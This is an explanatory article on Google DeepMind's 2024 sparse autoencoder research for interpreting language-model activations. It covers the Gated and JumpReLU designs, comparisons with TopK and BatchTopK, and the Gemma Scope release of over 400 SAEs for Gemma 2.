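# Google DeepMind's 2024 sparse autoencoder research and the Gemma Scope release

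## Sparse autoencoders and DeepMind's team before April 2024

In 2024 the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind published two improved designs for sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small neural networks that break a language model's internal activity into parts that people can try to interpret. The team then used the second design to build Gemma Scope, a free suite of more than 400 SAEs for Google's open Gemma 2 models. Training so many SAEs is expensive, so the release gave researchers outside the large AI laboratories tools that few of them could have made themselves.

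### Why single neurons are hard to interpret

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain how a neural network produces its outputs. A language model processes text as a series of tokens, each a word or part of a word. At each layer, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, for every token. Anyone with access to the model can print these numbers, but they aren't labeled with what they represent.

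Researchers can try to interpret a single neuron, which is one position in the list, by collecting the texts on which its number is high and looking for what they share. This works for some neurons in image models, such as those that respond to curves, but it mostly fails in language models. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model at the AI company Anthropic that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. They can infer little about what the model is computing from the fact that the neuron is active.

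According to the superposition hypothesis, a model represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions by giving each concept a direction, a particular mixture of neurons, instead of its own neuron. Each neuron then contributes to many directions, which would explain why it responds to many unrelated things. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at exact right angles to each other, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with n. Because these directions overlap slightly, when one concept is active, others appear slightly active too. This interference is tolerable if only a few concepts are present at any one time.

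*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed the effect in a small network trained to store five features in two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were usually present, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature at strength 1 shows up as about 0.31 (the cosine of 72 degrees) along each neighbour. A network can filter out that much noise if neighbouring features are rarely present together.

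Elhage and colleagues were themselves unsure how much of this carries over to real language models, and the question remains disputed. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, say it is still an open question whether the hypothesis is true or only useful. According to *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026), some interpretable features have a more complicated geometry than a single direction, although sparse methods can still help to find them. DeepMind's team (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) argued in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* that a faithful, sparse and interpretable breakdown of activations would be worth having even if part of the model's computation did not fit the hypothesis.

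### The standard sparse autoencoder

If the hypothesis is roughly right, the task is to recover the directions from the activations alone, without knowing in advance what the directions are or how many exist. Two groups did this in 2023 with nearly the same tool: Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic, and Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*.

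An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder takes an activation x, a vector of n numbers, and computes the strengths of M latents, where M (the width of the SAE) is usually much larger than n:

f(x) = ReLU(W(x − c) + b)

Here W is a matrix with one row for each latent, and b and c are learned offsets. ReLU is the function that replaces negative numbers with zero, so a latent is either off or has a positive strength. The decoder then rebuilds the activation:

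x̂ = D f(x) + c

Each column of the matrix D is the direction of one latent. The reconstruction x̂ is therefore the offset c plus a weighted sum of the directions of whichever latents are active. (The papers of this period call the latents "features", which invites confusion with the concepts that the model itself may use.) Training adjusts W, D, b and c so as to make this loss small on average over a large number of activations:

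L(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₁

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is the L1 penalty, which is the sum of all the latents' strengths multiplied by a number λ that the researcher chooses. A larger λ makes the SAE sparser. Halving every strength and doubling the length of every direction would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction, so the standard method prevents this by fixing the length of each direction at 1.

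Cunningham and colleagues used the same loss, with α in place of λ, and made the decoder's matrix the transpose of the encoder's, which halves the memory an SAE needs. They worked mainly on the residual stream of two small open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. The residual stream is the running sum through which each layer passes information to later ones. Bricken and colleagues used separate encoder and decoder matrices and studied a one-layer model with 512 neurons in the part they examined. They trained SAEs with widths from 512 to 131,072 on 8 billion activations and looked most closely at one with 4,096 latents.

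One of those latents responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. No single neuron came close to matching it. One of the researchers scored latents and neurons without knowing which was which, to see whether the typical latent was as clear as the chosen examples. The median score for neurons was 0, meaning that he could not guess what the neuron represented. For latents it was 12, on a scale where anything above 8 seemed quite interpretable. The test had only one rater and 162 latents and neurons in all, but the gap is wide, and latents also scored higher when a language model did the scoring.

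More powerful algorithms than an SAE exist for this kind of problem. Bricken and colleagues chose the SAE partly because it scales to billions of examples, and partly because they worried that a stronger method might find structure that the language model itself cannot access.

### Measuring sparsity and fidelity

The L1 penalty is a stand-in for L0, the average number of latents active on a token. L0 matters to a person reading an SAE's output because it is the number of parts they have to make sense of. But the gradient-based methods that train neural networks need a slope to follow, and L0 changes only in jumps, since an active latent adds one to the count whether its strength is 0.01 or 100. The L1 norm provides a slope because it grows with each latent's strength.

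For fidelity, researchers run the language model with the SAE's reconstruction in place of the real activation and see how much worse it predicts text. The increase in its prediction error, or loss, is the delta loss. An alternative is loss recovered, which sets this increase against the damage from replacing the activation with zeros:

loss recovered = 1 − (loss with SAE − normal loss) / (loss with zeros − normal loss)

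Loss recovered is 100% for a perfect SAE and 0% for one that always outputs zeros. In one of the DeepMind team's early experiments, on the older model GPT-2 XL, an SAE raised the loss from 2.88 to 3.06, while zeros raised it to more than 10. The SAE's delta loss was 0.18, and its loss recovered was about 97.5%.

That percentage makes the SAE look better than it is, because wiping out the whole residual stream, as in this case, destroys the model's predictions, and almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison. Wiping out one sublayer of a deep model may do very little harm, and the same delta loss would then give a much lower score. Google DeepMind's team therefore preferred delta loss for deep models and for the residual stream, while noting that it ignores how important the replaced component was. Bricken and colleagues reported 79% of the loss recovered for their main SAE and 94.5%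 for their widest, which had 131,072 latents, but advised treating such figures with considerable caution. Cunningham and colleagues' result sounds worse, as their reconstruction of one layer of Pythia-70M raised the model's perplexity (the exponential of its loss) from 25 to 40, a delta loss of about 0.47.

There is a trade-off between sparsity and fidelity because every extra active latent can bring the reconstruction closer to the original. With λ at zero, the SAE reconstructs well but may need hundreds of latents for a single token, too many to be a useful explanation. With λ very high, all the strengths fall to zero. Cunningham and colleagues looked for a bend in the curve between these extremes, where the SAE would have found the true features and more latents would stop helping. They found a smooth trade-off, which they took as some evidence that there is no single correct way to break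 up an activation. Similarly, the DeepMind team saw an obvious cliff at the true number of features in toy models with known features, but never saw one as clean in a language model.

The right L0 is a matter of judgement, so researchers compare two SAE designs at a range of L0 values rather than just one. They train each design at many values of λ and plot fidelity against L0. If one design's curve lies above the other's throughout, they call that design a Pareto improvement because it has higher fidelity at any given sparsity.

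### Shrinkage

Using L1 in place of L0 has a side effect, and a case with a single latent is enough to show it. Suppose that the latent's direction is exactly right and that its true strength is 1. The SAE only has to choose the strength f, and its loss is

(1 − f)² + λf

The slope of this expression is −2(1 − f) + λ, which is zero at f = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 1, training therefore settles on f = 0.5, although f = 1 would give a perfect reconstruction. The loss is 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75 at f = 0.5 and 0 + 1 = 1 at f = 1. One latent is active in both cases, so the smaller value of f does not make the representation sparser.

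This effect is called shrinkage. *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs* (Wright and Sharkey, February 2024) drew attention to it and worked out the general case. For a true strength g, the best f is g − λ/2, so the penalty subtracts the same amount from every latent. With λ = 1, a strength of 10 drops only to 9.5, but a strength of 0.4 drops to zero. Statisticians had long known the effect from the Lasso, a form of regression that uses the same penalty and has "shrinkage" as one of the words in its acronym.

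Wright and Sharkey also found shrinkage in real SAEs. When they trained SAEs on each layer of Pythia-70M, the reconstructions were less than 90% as long as the original activations in every layer but the last. To reduce the shrinkage, they froze the trained encoder and retrained the decoder with an adjustable scale for each latent and no L1 penalty. This removed only about 9% of the reconstruction error and 24% of the rise in perplexity. The simple theory was also incomplete. It predicts that how often a latent fires does not affect how much it shrinks, but in their measurements frequency mattered a good deal.

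An SAE trained with the L1 penalty may learn slightly wrong directions as well as wrong strengths, and rescaling the strengths afterwards cannot correct the directions. DeepMind's Gated SAE addresses this problem by changing the training itself.

### The team and its first progress update

Neel Nanda led the DeepMind team. Its other members on this work were Senthooran Rajamanoharan, Arthur Conmy, Tom Lieberum, Lewis Smith, Vikrant Varma and János Kramár, with Rohin Shah advising. On 19 April 2024 the team published *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team*, a collection of short reports on work that did not yet amount to a paper, modelled on the monthly updates of Anthropic's interpretability group. The team's two main goals were to scale SAEs to larger models and to do more basic science on them. The team expected some of the results to turn out wrong, and wrote in the full update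 that they were uncertain how useful interpretability research, including SAEs, would be for AI safety.

Partly to test that usefulness, Conmy and Nanda turned to steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a direction to its activations while it runs. Earlier work had made GPT-2 XL produce angry text by adding the difference between its activations on "Anger" and on "Calm". Conmy and Nanda ran the "Anger" activation through an SAE and found that the strongest latent, with 16% of the total strength, clearly represented anger. Adding that latent's direction produced more completions with angry words than adding the whole original vector, for the same damage to the model's ordinary predictions. They saw this as a sign that the SAE had found something the model uses, and not just a pattern in the data. The measure was crude because it only looked for words from a list, and it counted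 one completion that began by calling the reader a fool as not angry.

A second steering vector, meant to make the model talk about weddings, gave less clear results. Nearly all its main latents were interpretable, but when the researchers rebuilt the vector from the ones that looked relevant, it steered much worse than the original. Some important latents came from the sentence being subtracted ("I do not talk about weddings constantly"), and the researchers could not explain why. Removing two directions that responded to padding spaces from the original vector did help. Even a sensible label for a latent was evidently a poor predictor of its effect on steering.

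Other reports in the update covered SAE training. Many latents "die" early in training because the L1 penalty pushes them to zero, where ReLU passes back no signal that could revive them. In the SAE behind the anger result, more than half were dead. Rajamanoharan tested a remedy from Anthropic called ghost grads, which adds a loss term to reactivate dead latents, and found it less effective than the team's usual method of periodically resetting them. Scaling the extra term by the share of latents that were dead made it competitive, but not enough for the team to switch.

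Lieberum had Google's Gemini Ultra model write explanations of latents. In one latent, it found a pattern that the researchers had missed, though they reported looking for only 30 seconds. He warned that such automated scoring may favour latents that respond to a single token, so a new SAE design could score well by learning more of the easy latents and fewer of the subtle ones.

Smith's result bore most directly on what came next. He kept the decoders of trained SAEs but replaced the encoders with a slower search algorithm, which chose the active latents and their strengths for each activation. With the same directions and the same L0, this recovered noticeably more of the language model's loss, so the standard encoder was not making full use of the decoder's directions. He also found that SAEs trained with many active latents had learned better directions than sparser ones, even when only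 a few latents could be active. In a one-layer model, directions from an SAE with an L0 of about 100 beat those from an SAE trained for an L0 of 20 when both were used at an L0 of 20. It was less certain that the strengths chosen by the search were as interpretable as the encoder's, because the two methods barely agreed on weakly active latents. In its summary of the update, Google DeepMind also announced a forthcoming paper on a new SAE architecture, which it described as a moderate Pareto improvement.

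## Two new designs: Gated SAEs in April 2024 and JumpReLU SAEs in July

The encoder of a standard SAE detects which latents are active on a token and estimates how strong each of them is. Only detection needs the L1 penalty, but the penalty also shrinks the estimated strengths. The Gated SAE, which DeepMind's team published in late April 2024, uses a separate path through the encoder for each task and applies the penalty to the values used for detection.

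### How a Gated SAE works

For an activation x, the gate path computes one number for each latent:

π(x) = W_gate(x − c) + b_gate

If the number is positive, the latent is on; otherwise it is off. The magnitude path computes the strengths:

m(x) = ReLU(W_mag(x − c) + b_mag)

For each latent, the encoder outputs the strength from the magnitude path if the gate is open and zero if it is closed. Only the sign of π affects the output.

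Two separate matrices would increase the SAE's parameter count by 50%. Rajamanoharan and colleagues avoided this by making each row of W_mag a rescaled copy of the corresponding row of W_gate. Both paths then use the same direction for each latent, but each path has its own scale and offset. A Gated SAE with M latents therefore has only 2M more parameters than a standard one.

The loss has three parts:

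L(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖ReLU(π(x))‖₁ + ‖x − x̂_frozen(ReLU(π(x)))‖²

The first part of the loss is the usual reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, applied to the gate's positive values instead of to the strengths. The gate's on/off output, like L0, would give training no slope to follow. The third part is the reconstruction error when the gate's positive values are used as the strengths. In a comment on the announcement by Rajamanoharan and colleagues, Rohin Shah explained that without this third part, the gate would learn from the penalty alone, and the easiest way to reduce the penalty is to switch every latent off.

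The gate's values shrink as the strengths do in a standard SAE, but this is harmless because only their sign affects the output. The third part of the loss also uses a frozen copy of the decoder, so it trains the gate without changing the decoder's directions. Those directions are trained only on reconstructions that use the magnitude path's strengths. However, the two paths share the encoder's directions, so the penalty still influences the directions that the magnitude path uses.

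Running the decoder twice adds 50% to the compute for each training step. Total training time usually grows by much less, because generating the language model's activations or reading them from disk takes up much of that time.

### Tests on three language models

The team compared Gated and standard SAEs on GELU-1L, a one-layer model, and on two larger open models, Pythia-2.8B and Google's Gemma-7B. In the larger models, it trained SAEs on the residual stream and on the outputs of the attention sublayers, which move information between tokens, and the MLP sublayers, which process each token separately. To make up for the extra compute that Gated SAEs need, the team gave the standard SAEs 50% more latents, usually 196,608 instead of 131,072.

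Gated SAEs still had higher fidelity at a given L0. At many sites they needed about half as many active latents for the same fidelity. At layer 20 of Gemma-7B's residual stream, for example, a Gated SAE with an L0 of 12.3 raised the language model's loss from 2.54 to 3.03, and a standard SAE needed an L0 of 27.8 to do as well. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found a Pareto improvement at every site in Pythia-2.8B, and at all but one of the MLP and residual-stream sites in Gemma-7B.

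Some of the standard SAEs were weak baselines. At layer 6 of Gemma-7B's residual stream, only 5% to 39% of their latents were alive, compared with over 90% in most of the Gated SAEs. Dead latents are unlikely to explain the gap at layer 20, though, because the standard SAE in that example had more live latents than the Gated one.

The team also measured shrinkage with γ, which is 1 when the reconstructions have the right overall scale and below 1 when they are too small. In the layer 20 example, γ was 0.88 for the standard SAE and 1.00 for the Gated SAE. Gated SAEs also had values close to 1 on GELU-1L and Pythia-2.8B, while the standard SAEs' reconstructions shrank more as λ increased.

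To check whether better reconstructions made the latents harder to understand, the team ran a rating study. Five people rated 150 latents from Pythia-2.8B and seven rated 192 from Gemma-7B, answering "yes", "maybe" or "no" to whether each was interpretable, without knowing which kind of SAE it came from. With "yes" counting as 2 and "no" as 0, Gated latents scored 0.13 higher on average, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26. A test of whether they were more interpretable gave p = .060, just short of the usual standard for significance, and the team concluded only that the two kinds were comparable. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues noted in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, the later conference version of the paper, that all the raters were authors or colleagues with experience of interpreting SAE latents.

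### Where the improvement comes from

An experiment on GELU-1L suggests that most of the Gated SAE's improvement comes from better directions in the encoder, the decoder or both, rather than from removing shrinkage. Rajamanoharan and colleagues froze the directions of standard SAEs and trained only a new scale and offset for each latent's strength. This removed the shrinkage but produced only a small part of the improvement.

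To compare the decoders alone, the team replaced the encoders with a slower search algorithm, as Smith had done in the April progress update. Gated decoders had a small advantage at most levels of sparsity. However, the best standard decoder, from an SAE with an L0 of about 99, was roughly as good as the best Gated one, from an SAE with an L0 of about 20. The Gated encoder also came closer to the search algorithm's results than the standard encoder did. So a good part of the gain seems to come from using the decoder's directions better.

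In tests that changed individual parts of the design on GELU-1L, unfreezing the decoder in the third term of the loss made the results worse, which supports keeping the penalty's influence as narrow as possible. Giving the two paths entirely separate directions also made the results slightly worse, despite the extra parameters.

The paper notes that pruning weakly active latents from a trained standard SAE might close some of the gap with little harm to the reconstruction, but the team did not test this. Standard SAEs tend to have many such latents, which add to L0 but contribute little to the reconstruction. A Gated SAE has a threshold that removes them.

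### From a gate to a threshold

The shared directions have a further consequence: the two paths are equivalent to one path with a threshold. Let a be the value of x − c along a latent's encoder direction. The gate is open when a + b_gate is above zero. The magnitude path computes z = s·a + b_mag, where s is its positive scale. Multiplying the gate's condition by s and rearranging gives

z > b_mag − s·b_gate

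The right-hand side is a constant, θ. An encoder that computes only z, and sets it to zero unless it is above θ, has the same output as the Gated encoder. The function that does this is called JumpReLU:

JumpReLU(z) = z if z > θ, and 0 otherwise

With a threshold of 0.5, JumpReLU turns inputs of 0.4, 0.9 and 2.0 into 0, 0.9 and 2.0. A standard ReLU encoder can remove the 0.4 by lowering its offset by 0.5, but its outputs are then 0, 0.4 and 1.5. Interference often gives a small positive value to a latent that should be off, so a standard encoder either leaves such latents active or underestimates the ones that should be on.

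If a Gated SAE is a JumpReLU SAE in disguise, the second path and the third part of the loss are only a way of training the threshold. In July, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, showed how to train it directly, with a simpler loss:

L(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₀

The last term is λ times the number of active latents, so it does not penalize the strengths of those latents.

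An ideal case with one latent shows where the threshold should settle. Suppose the latent's direction is exactly right, has length 1 and overlaps with no other. Dropping the latent when its strength is z adds z² to the reconstruction error and removes λ from the sparsity penalty, so the two changes balance at z = √λ. With λ = 0.25, the threshold is 0.5. Dropping a strength of 0.4 adds 0.16 and removes 0.25, which lowers the total loss. Dropping a strength of 0.9 would add 0.81, so the latent stays on at its full strength.

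### Training through the jump

Researchers had avoided a loss of this kind because L0 changes only in jumps, so ordinary gradients can't train the threshold. If a latent's value on some token is 0.9, moving the threshold from 0.50 to 0.51 doesn't change the loss. The loss jumps when the threshold passes 0.9, but its slope is zero everywhere else.

The way round this is that training aims to reduce the average loss over a very large number of tokens. On a few of those tokens the latent's value lies between 0.50 and 0.51, and moving the threshold switches it off there. The average loss therefore changes smoothly as the threshold moves. Rajamanoharan and colleagues derived its slope:

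slope = (E[2θ d·(x − x̂) | z = θ] − λ) · p(θ)

Here d is the latent's direction in the decoder, and p(θ) is the density of tokens on which the latent's value is at the threshold. The E[…] term is the average reconstruction error added by switching the latent off on those tokens. If this average is larger than λ, the slope is positive and training lowers the threshold, and if it is smaller, training raises the threshold.

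Hardly any token has a value exactly at the threshold, so the team estimated the slope from tokens within a narrow window around it. They scaled the activations to have a mean squared length of 1 and used a window 0.001 wide. A narrower window makes the estimate noisier because it contains fewer tokens, and a wider one makes it more biased.

The training code does this with straight-through estimators, an old method for training networks that contain steps. It computes the output with the real jump, but computes the gradients with a substitute slope that is nonzero only inside the window. The paper's contribution was to prove that, with the right substitute slopes, this method produces exactly the windowed estimate of the slope described above. Only the thresholds get a gradient from the sparsity penalty, so the other parameters learn only to reconstruct the activation.

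### JumpReLU against its rivals

By July, OpenAI had introduced a competitor to the Gated SAE, the TopK SAE, in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024). A TopK encoder keeps the K largest values on each token and sets the rest to zero. It needs no sparsity penalty, and the researcher chooses L0 directly by setting K. The drawback is that every token gets the same number of latents, regardless of how much there is to represent.

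Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained JumpReLU, Gated and TopK SAEs with about 131,000 latents on the residual stream and the attention and MLP sublayer outputs of Gemma 2 9B, at layers 9, 20 and 31. They used 8 billion tokens for each SAE. At a given L0, JumpReLU SAEs consistently had a lower delta loss than Gated SAEs, and they matched TopK SAEs or, often, did slightly better. JumpReLU SAEs also had few dead latents without resetting, whereas about 40% of the latents in the original kind of Gated SAE were dead at layer 20.

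Five people then each rated one latent from each of 81 SAEs, 405 ratings in total, and found the three designs similarly interpretable. For an automated score, Google's Gemini Flash model wrote an explanation of each latent and used it to predict the latent's strength on each token. The correlation between predicted and actual strengths was slightly higher on average for JumpReLU than for Gated SAEs, but the correlation varied much more from latent to latent than between designs. Gemini Flash made its predictions on the same texts it had used to write the explanations, so the scores are weak evidence of whether an explanation holds on new text.

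The team called JumpReLU "a mild improvement", partly because it takes less compute to train. It needs neither the Gated SAE's second pass through the decoder nor the partial sorting in TopK. In its announcement, Google DeepMind described it as "Gated SAEs++" and said that existing code for Gated SAEs should run it. The main comparison covered only one language model, although preliminary experiments on the Pythia models gave very similar results. The team also did not know how well its measures predicted whether an SAE would be useful.

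*BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) soon introduced another design that did about as well. It applies the TopK rule to a whole batch of tokens at once. The encoder keeps the n × K largest values across a batch of n tokens, so one token may use a single latent and another more than 80. After training, a fixed threshold replaces this selection, which turns the model into a JumpReLU SAE with the same threshold for every latent.

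On GPT-2 Small, BatchTopK beat both TopK and JumpReLU. On Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK reconstructed activations more accurately than JumpReLU at all three sparsity levels, but it did less damage to the language model's predictions only at the sparsest level, K = 16. Bussmann and colleagues trained each SAE on 1 billion tokens, an eighth of the number in DeepMind's July comparison, and did not assess interpretability.

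The BatchTopK paper presents control over sparsity as the method's main advantage over JumpReLU, since a researcher who wants a JumpReLU SAE with a particular L0 has to try several values of λ. But the July paper had already shown that replacing the penalty with λ(L0/target − 1)² produces JumpReLU SAEs close to a chosen L0, with a similar trade-off between sparsity and fidelity.

### Latents that are active on many tokens

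JumpReLU and TopK SAEs have more latents that are active on over 10% of tokens than Gated SAEs do. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that these latents tended to be less interpretable than others. They never made up more than 0.06% of an SAE, or about 80 latents out of 131,000, but 80 such latents would account for eight or more of the active latents on an average token.

The L0 penalty does little to prevent this, because it depends only on the average frequency. One latent active on half of all tokens adds as much to the penalty as 500 latents each active on one token in a thousand. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues added a term that grows with the square of each latent's frequency, which barely affects rare latents but heavily penalizes very frequent ones. In SAEs trained on layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, the new term largely eliminated the very frequent latents.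 Reconstruction was slightly worse than with the ordinary L0 penalty, but compared well with Gated and TopK SAEs.

The usual interpretability score counts every latent equally, so a few dozen obscure latents hardly change it even if they activate on every other token. Smith and colleagues therefore also weighted latents by frequency. On this measure, SAEs trained with the new penalty tended to score better than standard JumpReLU SAEs, although Gated SAEs seemed to do best at low L0. The team was unsure whether this was a real improvement, because the penalty might just split one obscure, frequent latent into several obscure, rarer ones, or it might remove latents that represent something real.

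Later evidence makes the second worry more serious. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025), Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, including Rajamanoharan, removed from Gemma 2 2B's activations the directions that an SAE's very frequent latents covered. A new SAE trained on what was left learned almost no very frequent latents. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of rarer latents, the new SAE did learn very frequent ones. This suggests that very frequent latents reflect something in the language model's activations and are not just a by-product of SAE training.

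Sun and colleagues identified what some of them represent. Some track how far the current token is from the start of a sentence, paragraph or text. Others raise or lower the probability of all tokens that begin with a certain letter, and one pair affects how spread out the model's next-token probabilities are. A signal such as position is relevant to almost every prediction, so it makes sense for it to be present all the time.

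Many of the very frequent latents come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* had reported such pairs in GPT-2 Small and conjectured that they were a training failure in which one latent cancels out the other's mistakes. Sun and colleagues interpret each pair as the two halves of a single line. A latent's strength cannot be negative, so an SAE needs two latents to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative. If they are right, a penalty on frequency would discourage the SAE from representing quantities that the language model uses on almost every token.

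## Gemma Scope: what was released in summer 2024, and why

When Google DeepMind announced the JumpReLU design in July 2024, it also promised to release hundreds of JumpReLU SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and 9B within a few weeks, and invited researchers to apply for early access to the 9B ones. *Smaller, Safer, More Transparent* (Nanda, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) announced the full suite, Gemma Scope, on 31 July, the same day Gemma 2 2B came out. The paper *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) set out the technical details in August.

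### Why a whole suite

Steering vectors take little compute to make, as do linear probes, which are simple classifiers that detect one chosen property in a model's activations. SAEs can take a great deal of compute and be hard to train, and according to Lieberum and colleagues, this limited how ambitious interpretability research could be. Most SAE work had used either small models or a single layer of a larger one. Some of the larger models were proprietary, so outsiders could not build on those results.

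An SAE at one layer shows what the model represents there, but not which earlier latents produced a given latent or what later layers do with it. Tracing such a chain from input to output is called circuit analysis, and it needs SAEs throughout the model. The team thought circuit analysis on larger models might be needed to explain, for example, chain of thought, in which a model reasons step by step in writing before it answers.

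Other groups had already released SAEs. OpenAI had covered every layer and sublayer of GPT-2 Small, but that model dates from 2019. For more recent models, such as Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, the available SAEs covered only the residual stream, and often only a few layers. In the November 2024 workshop version of their paper, Lieberum and colleagues described Gemma Scope as the first release to cover all layers and sublayers of recent, capable models of this size. They also hoped that using the computing power and energy once would save other researchers from repeatedly training their own SAEs.

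In its announcement, *Gemma Scope* (2024), Google DeepMind said it hoped to make Gemma 2 "the best model family for open mechanistic interpretability research". In the longer term, the team hoped this research would lead to better safeguards against hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and against deception by autonomous AI agents.

### What the suite contains

Gemma Scope has SAEs for three sites in each layer: the residual stream at the end of the layer, the output of the MLP sublayer, and a point inside the attention sublayer. The attention sublayer has several units, called heads, that work in parallel. Its SAE takes the outputs of all the heads, joined into one list, before the model mixes them.

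| Gemma 2 model | Where the SAEs are | Widths |
|---|---|---|
| 2B | All 26 layers, all three sites | 16,384 and 65,536 |
| 2B | Residual stream, layer 12 | 32,768, 131,072, 262,144 and 524,288 |
| 2B | Residual stream, layers 5, 12 and 19 | 1,048,576 |
| 9B | All 42 layers, all three sites | 16,384 and 131,072 |
| 9B | Residual stream, layer 20 | 32,768, 65,536, 262,144 and 524,288 |
| 9B | Residual stream, layers 9, 20 and 31 | 1,048,576 |
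| 27B | Residual stream, layers 10, 22 and 34 | 131,072 |
| 9B, chat version | Residual stream, layers 9, 20 and 31 | 16,384 and 131,072 |

The team's figure of "more than 400" SAEs comes mainly from the two rows that cover every layer. The 2B model has 156 SAEs (26 layers × 3 sites × 2 widths) and the 9B model has 252 (42 × 3 × 2), for a total of 408. The other rows add 23. The 408 SAEs have about 25 million latents, and the six SAEs with a million latents each bring the total to over 30 million, although many latents probably duplicate one another. The team also trained several versions of each SAE at different levels of sparsity, and released more than 2,000 SAEs counting every version.

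The suite also includes transcoders for the MLP sublayers of Gemma 2 2B. An SAE reconstructs its own input, so an SAE on an MLP's output describes what the MLP computed but not how. A transcoder predicts the MLP's output from the MLP's input, also using a small number of active latents. It can therefore replace the whole MLP, which makes circuits easier to trace because each latent reads certain directions in the input and writes one direction to the output.

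At the same L0, the transcoders degraded the language model's predictions more than the SAEs on the MLP outputs. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda had found the opposite on GPT-2 Small. Lieberum and colleagues could not tell why the results differed. They suggested that transcoders may scale worse to larger or more modern models, that JumpReLU may help SAEs more than transcoders, or that there may be a mistake in their own code or the earlier study's.

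The SAEs have a CC-BY-4.0 licence, so anyone may use, change and redistribute them, even commercially, as long as they credit the source. The Gemma 2 models have a separate licence, written by Google. The download page, Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope*, links to tutorials on loading the SAEs and training new ones.

### Training on stored activations

The team ran the Gemma 2 models on text similar to the training data of the first Gemma models and saved the activations to disk. They trained the narrowest SAEs on 4 billion tokens, those with a million latents on 16 billion, and all the others on 8 billion.

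An activation in the residual stream of Gemma 2 9B has 3,584 numbers, according to *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026), and the team stored each number in 4 bytes. For one site in one layer, that comes to

8,000,000,000 × 3,584 × 4 bytes ≈ 115 trillion bytes ≈ 104 tebibytes

Storing the activations from all the sites and layers of the 2B and 9B models took about 17 pebibytes (a pebibyte is 1,024 tebibytes). Data for the longer training runs and the 27B model, plus some spare data, brought the total to about 20 pebibytes, which Google DeepMind compared to a million copies of English Wikipedia.

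The team stored the activations rather than generating them afresh for each SAE because, at each site, it trained SAEs with several widths and levels of sparsity on the same activations, and it wanted to be able to retrain any of them later. It calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days typically cost at most a tenth as much as generating them one more time. Lieberum and colleagues noted that generating them afresh could be better for a group that had limited or slow disks, or that knew all its training settings in advance.

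Disk speed was a problem for DeepMind too. An SAE is very small compared with a language model, so it processes its training data quickly. On eight of Google's TPU v3 chips, an SAE with 131,072 latents could process a batch of 4,096 activations in 45 milliseconds. At that rate, 8 billion tokens take about a day, but the disks have to deliver more than a gibibyte per second. The team therefore had all the SAEs at one site read from shared servers, which fetched each piece of data once and passed it to every training job that needed it.

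Extracting activations from the language model was itself difficult. DeepMind works mainly in JAX, a programming library that gains speed by compiling a model into a single optimized program. In its April progress update, DeepMind described one resulting problem. JAX can treat a model's identical layers as one loop, which compiles quickly, but requesting one layer's activations with the existing tool could make the program store every layer's activations and run out of memory.

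Along with Gemma Scope, the team released Mishax, an internal tool it had used to access Gemma 2's activations. Mishax can insert instructions into another library's code when it runs, so researchers can read or replace activations without maintaining a modified copy of the model's code. The tool's documentation, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Mishax*, recommends using this method sparingly because it can make code harder to maintain.

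DeepMind's paper put the total compute at over 20% of that used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and its announcement put it at about 15% of that used to train Gemma 2 9B. The two figures are consistent under the common rule of thumb that training takes six operations per parameter per token. Gemma 2 9B has about 9 billion parameters and, according to *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness*, trained on 8 trillion tokens. That makes about 4.3 × 10²³ operations, and 15% of it is 6.5 × 10²². GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters but trained on only 300 billion tokens. That makes about 3.2 × 10²³ operations, and 20% of it is 6.3 × 10²². The Gemma comparison leaves out the compute used to produce the larger model's predictions from which Gemma 2 9B learned.

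### How well the SAEs performed

Lieberum and colleagues cautioned that researchers had not agreed on a reliable way to measure SAE quality. They relied mainly on delta loss, but also reported the fraction of variance unexplained, which is the SAE's reconstruction error divided by the error from always guessing the average activation. For interpretability, they pointed to the ratings in the July paper, which covered only three layers of the 9B model.

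Delta loss was consistently higher for SAEs on the residual stream than for those on the attention and MLP sublayers, although the fraction of variance unexplained was about the same at all three sites. The team attributes this to how little a single sublayer adds to the residual stream. If an MLP's output is a tenth as long as the residual stream, for example, a 30% error in that output is only a 3% error in the stream. A low delta loss on a sublayer is therefore weak evidence that the SAE has captured what the sublayer does.

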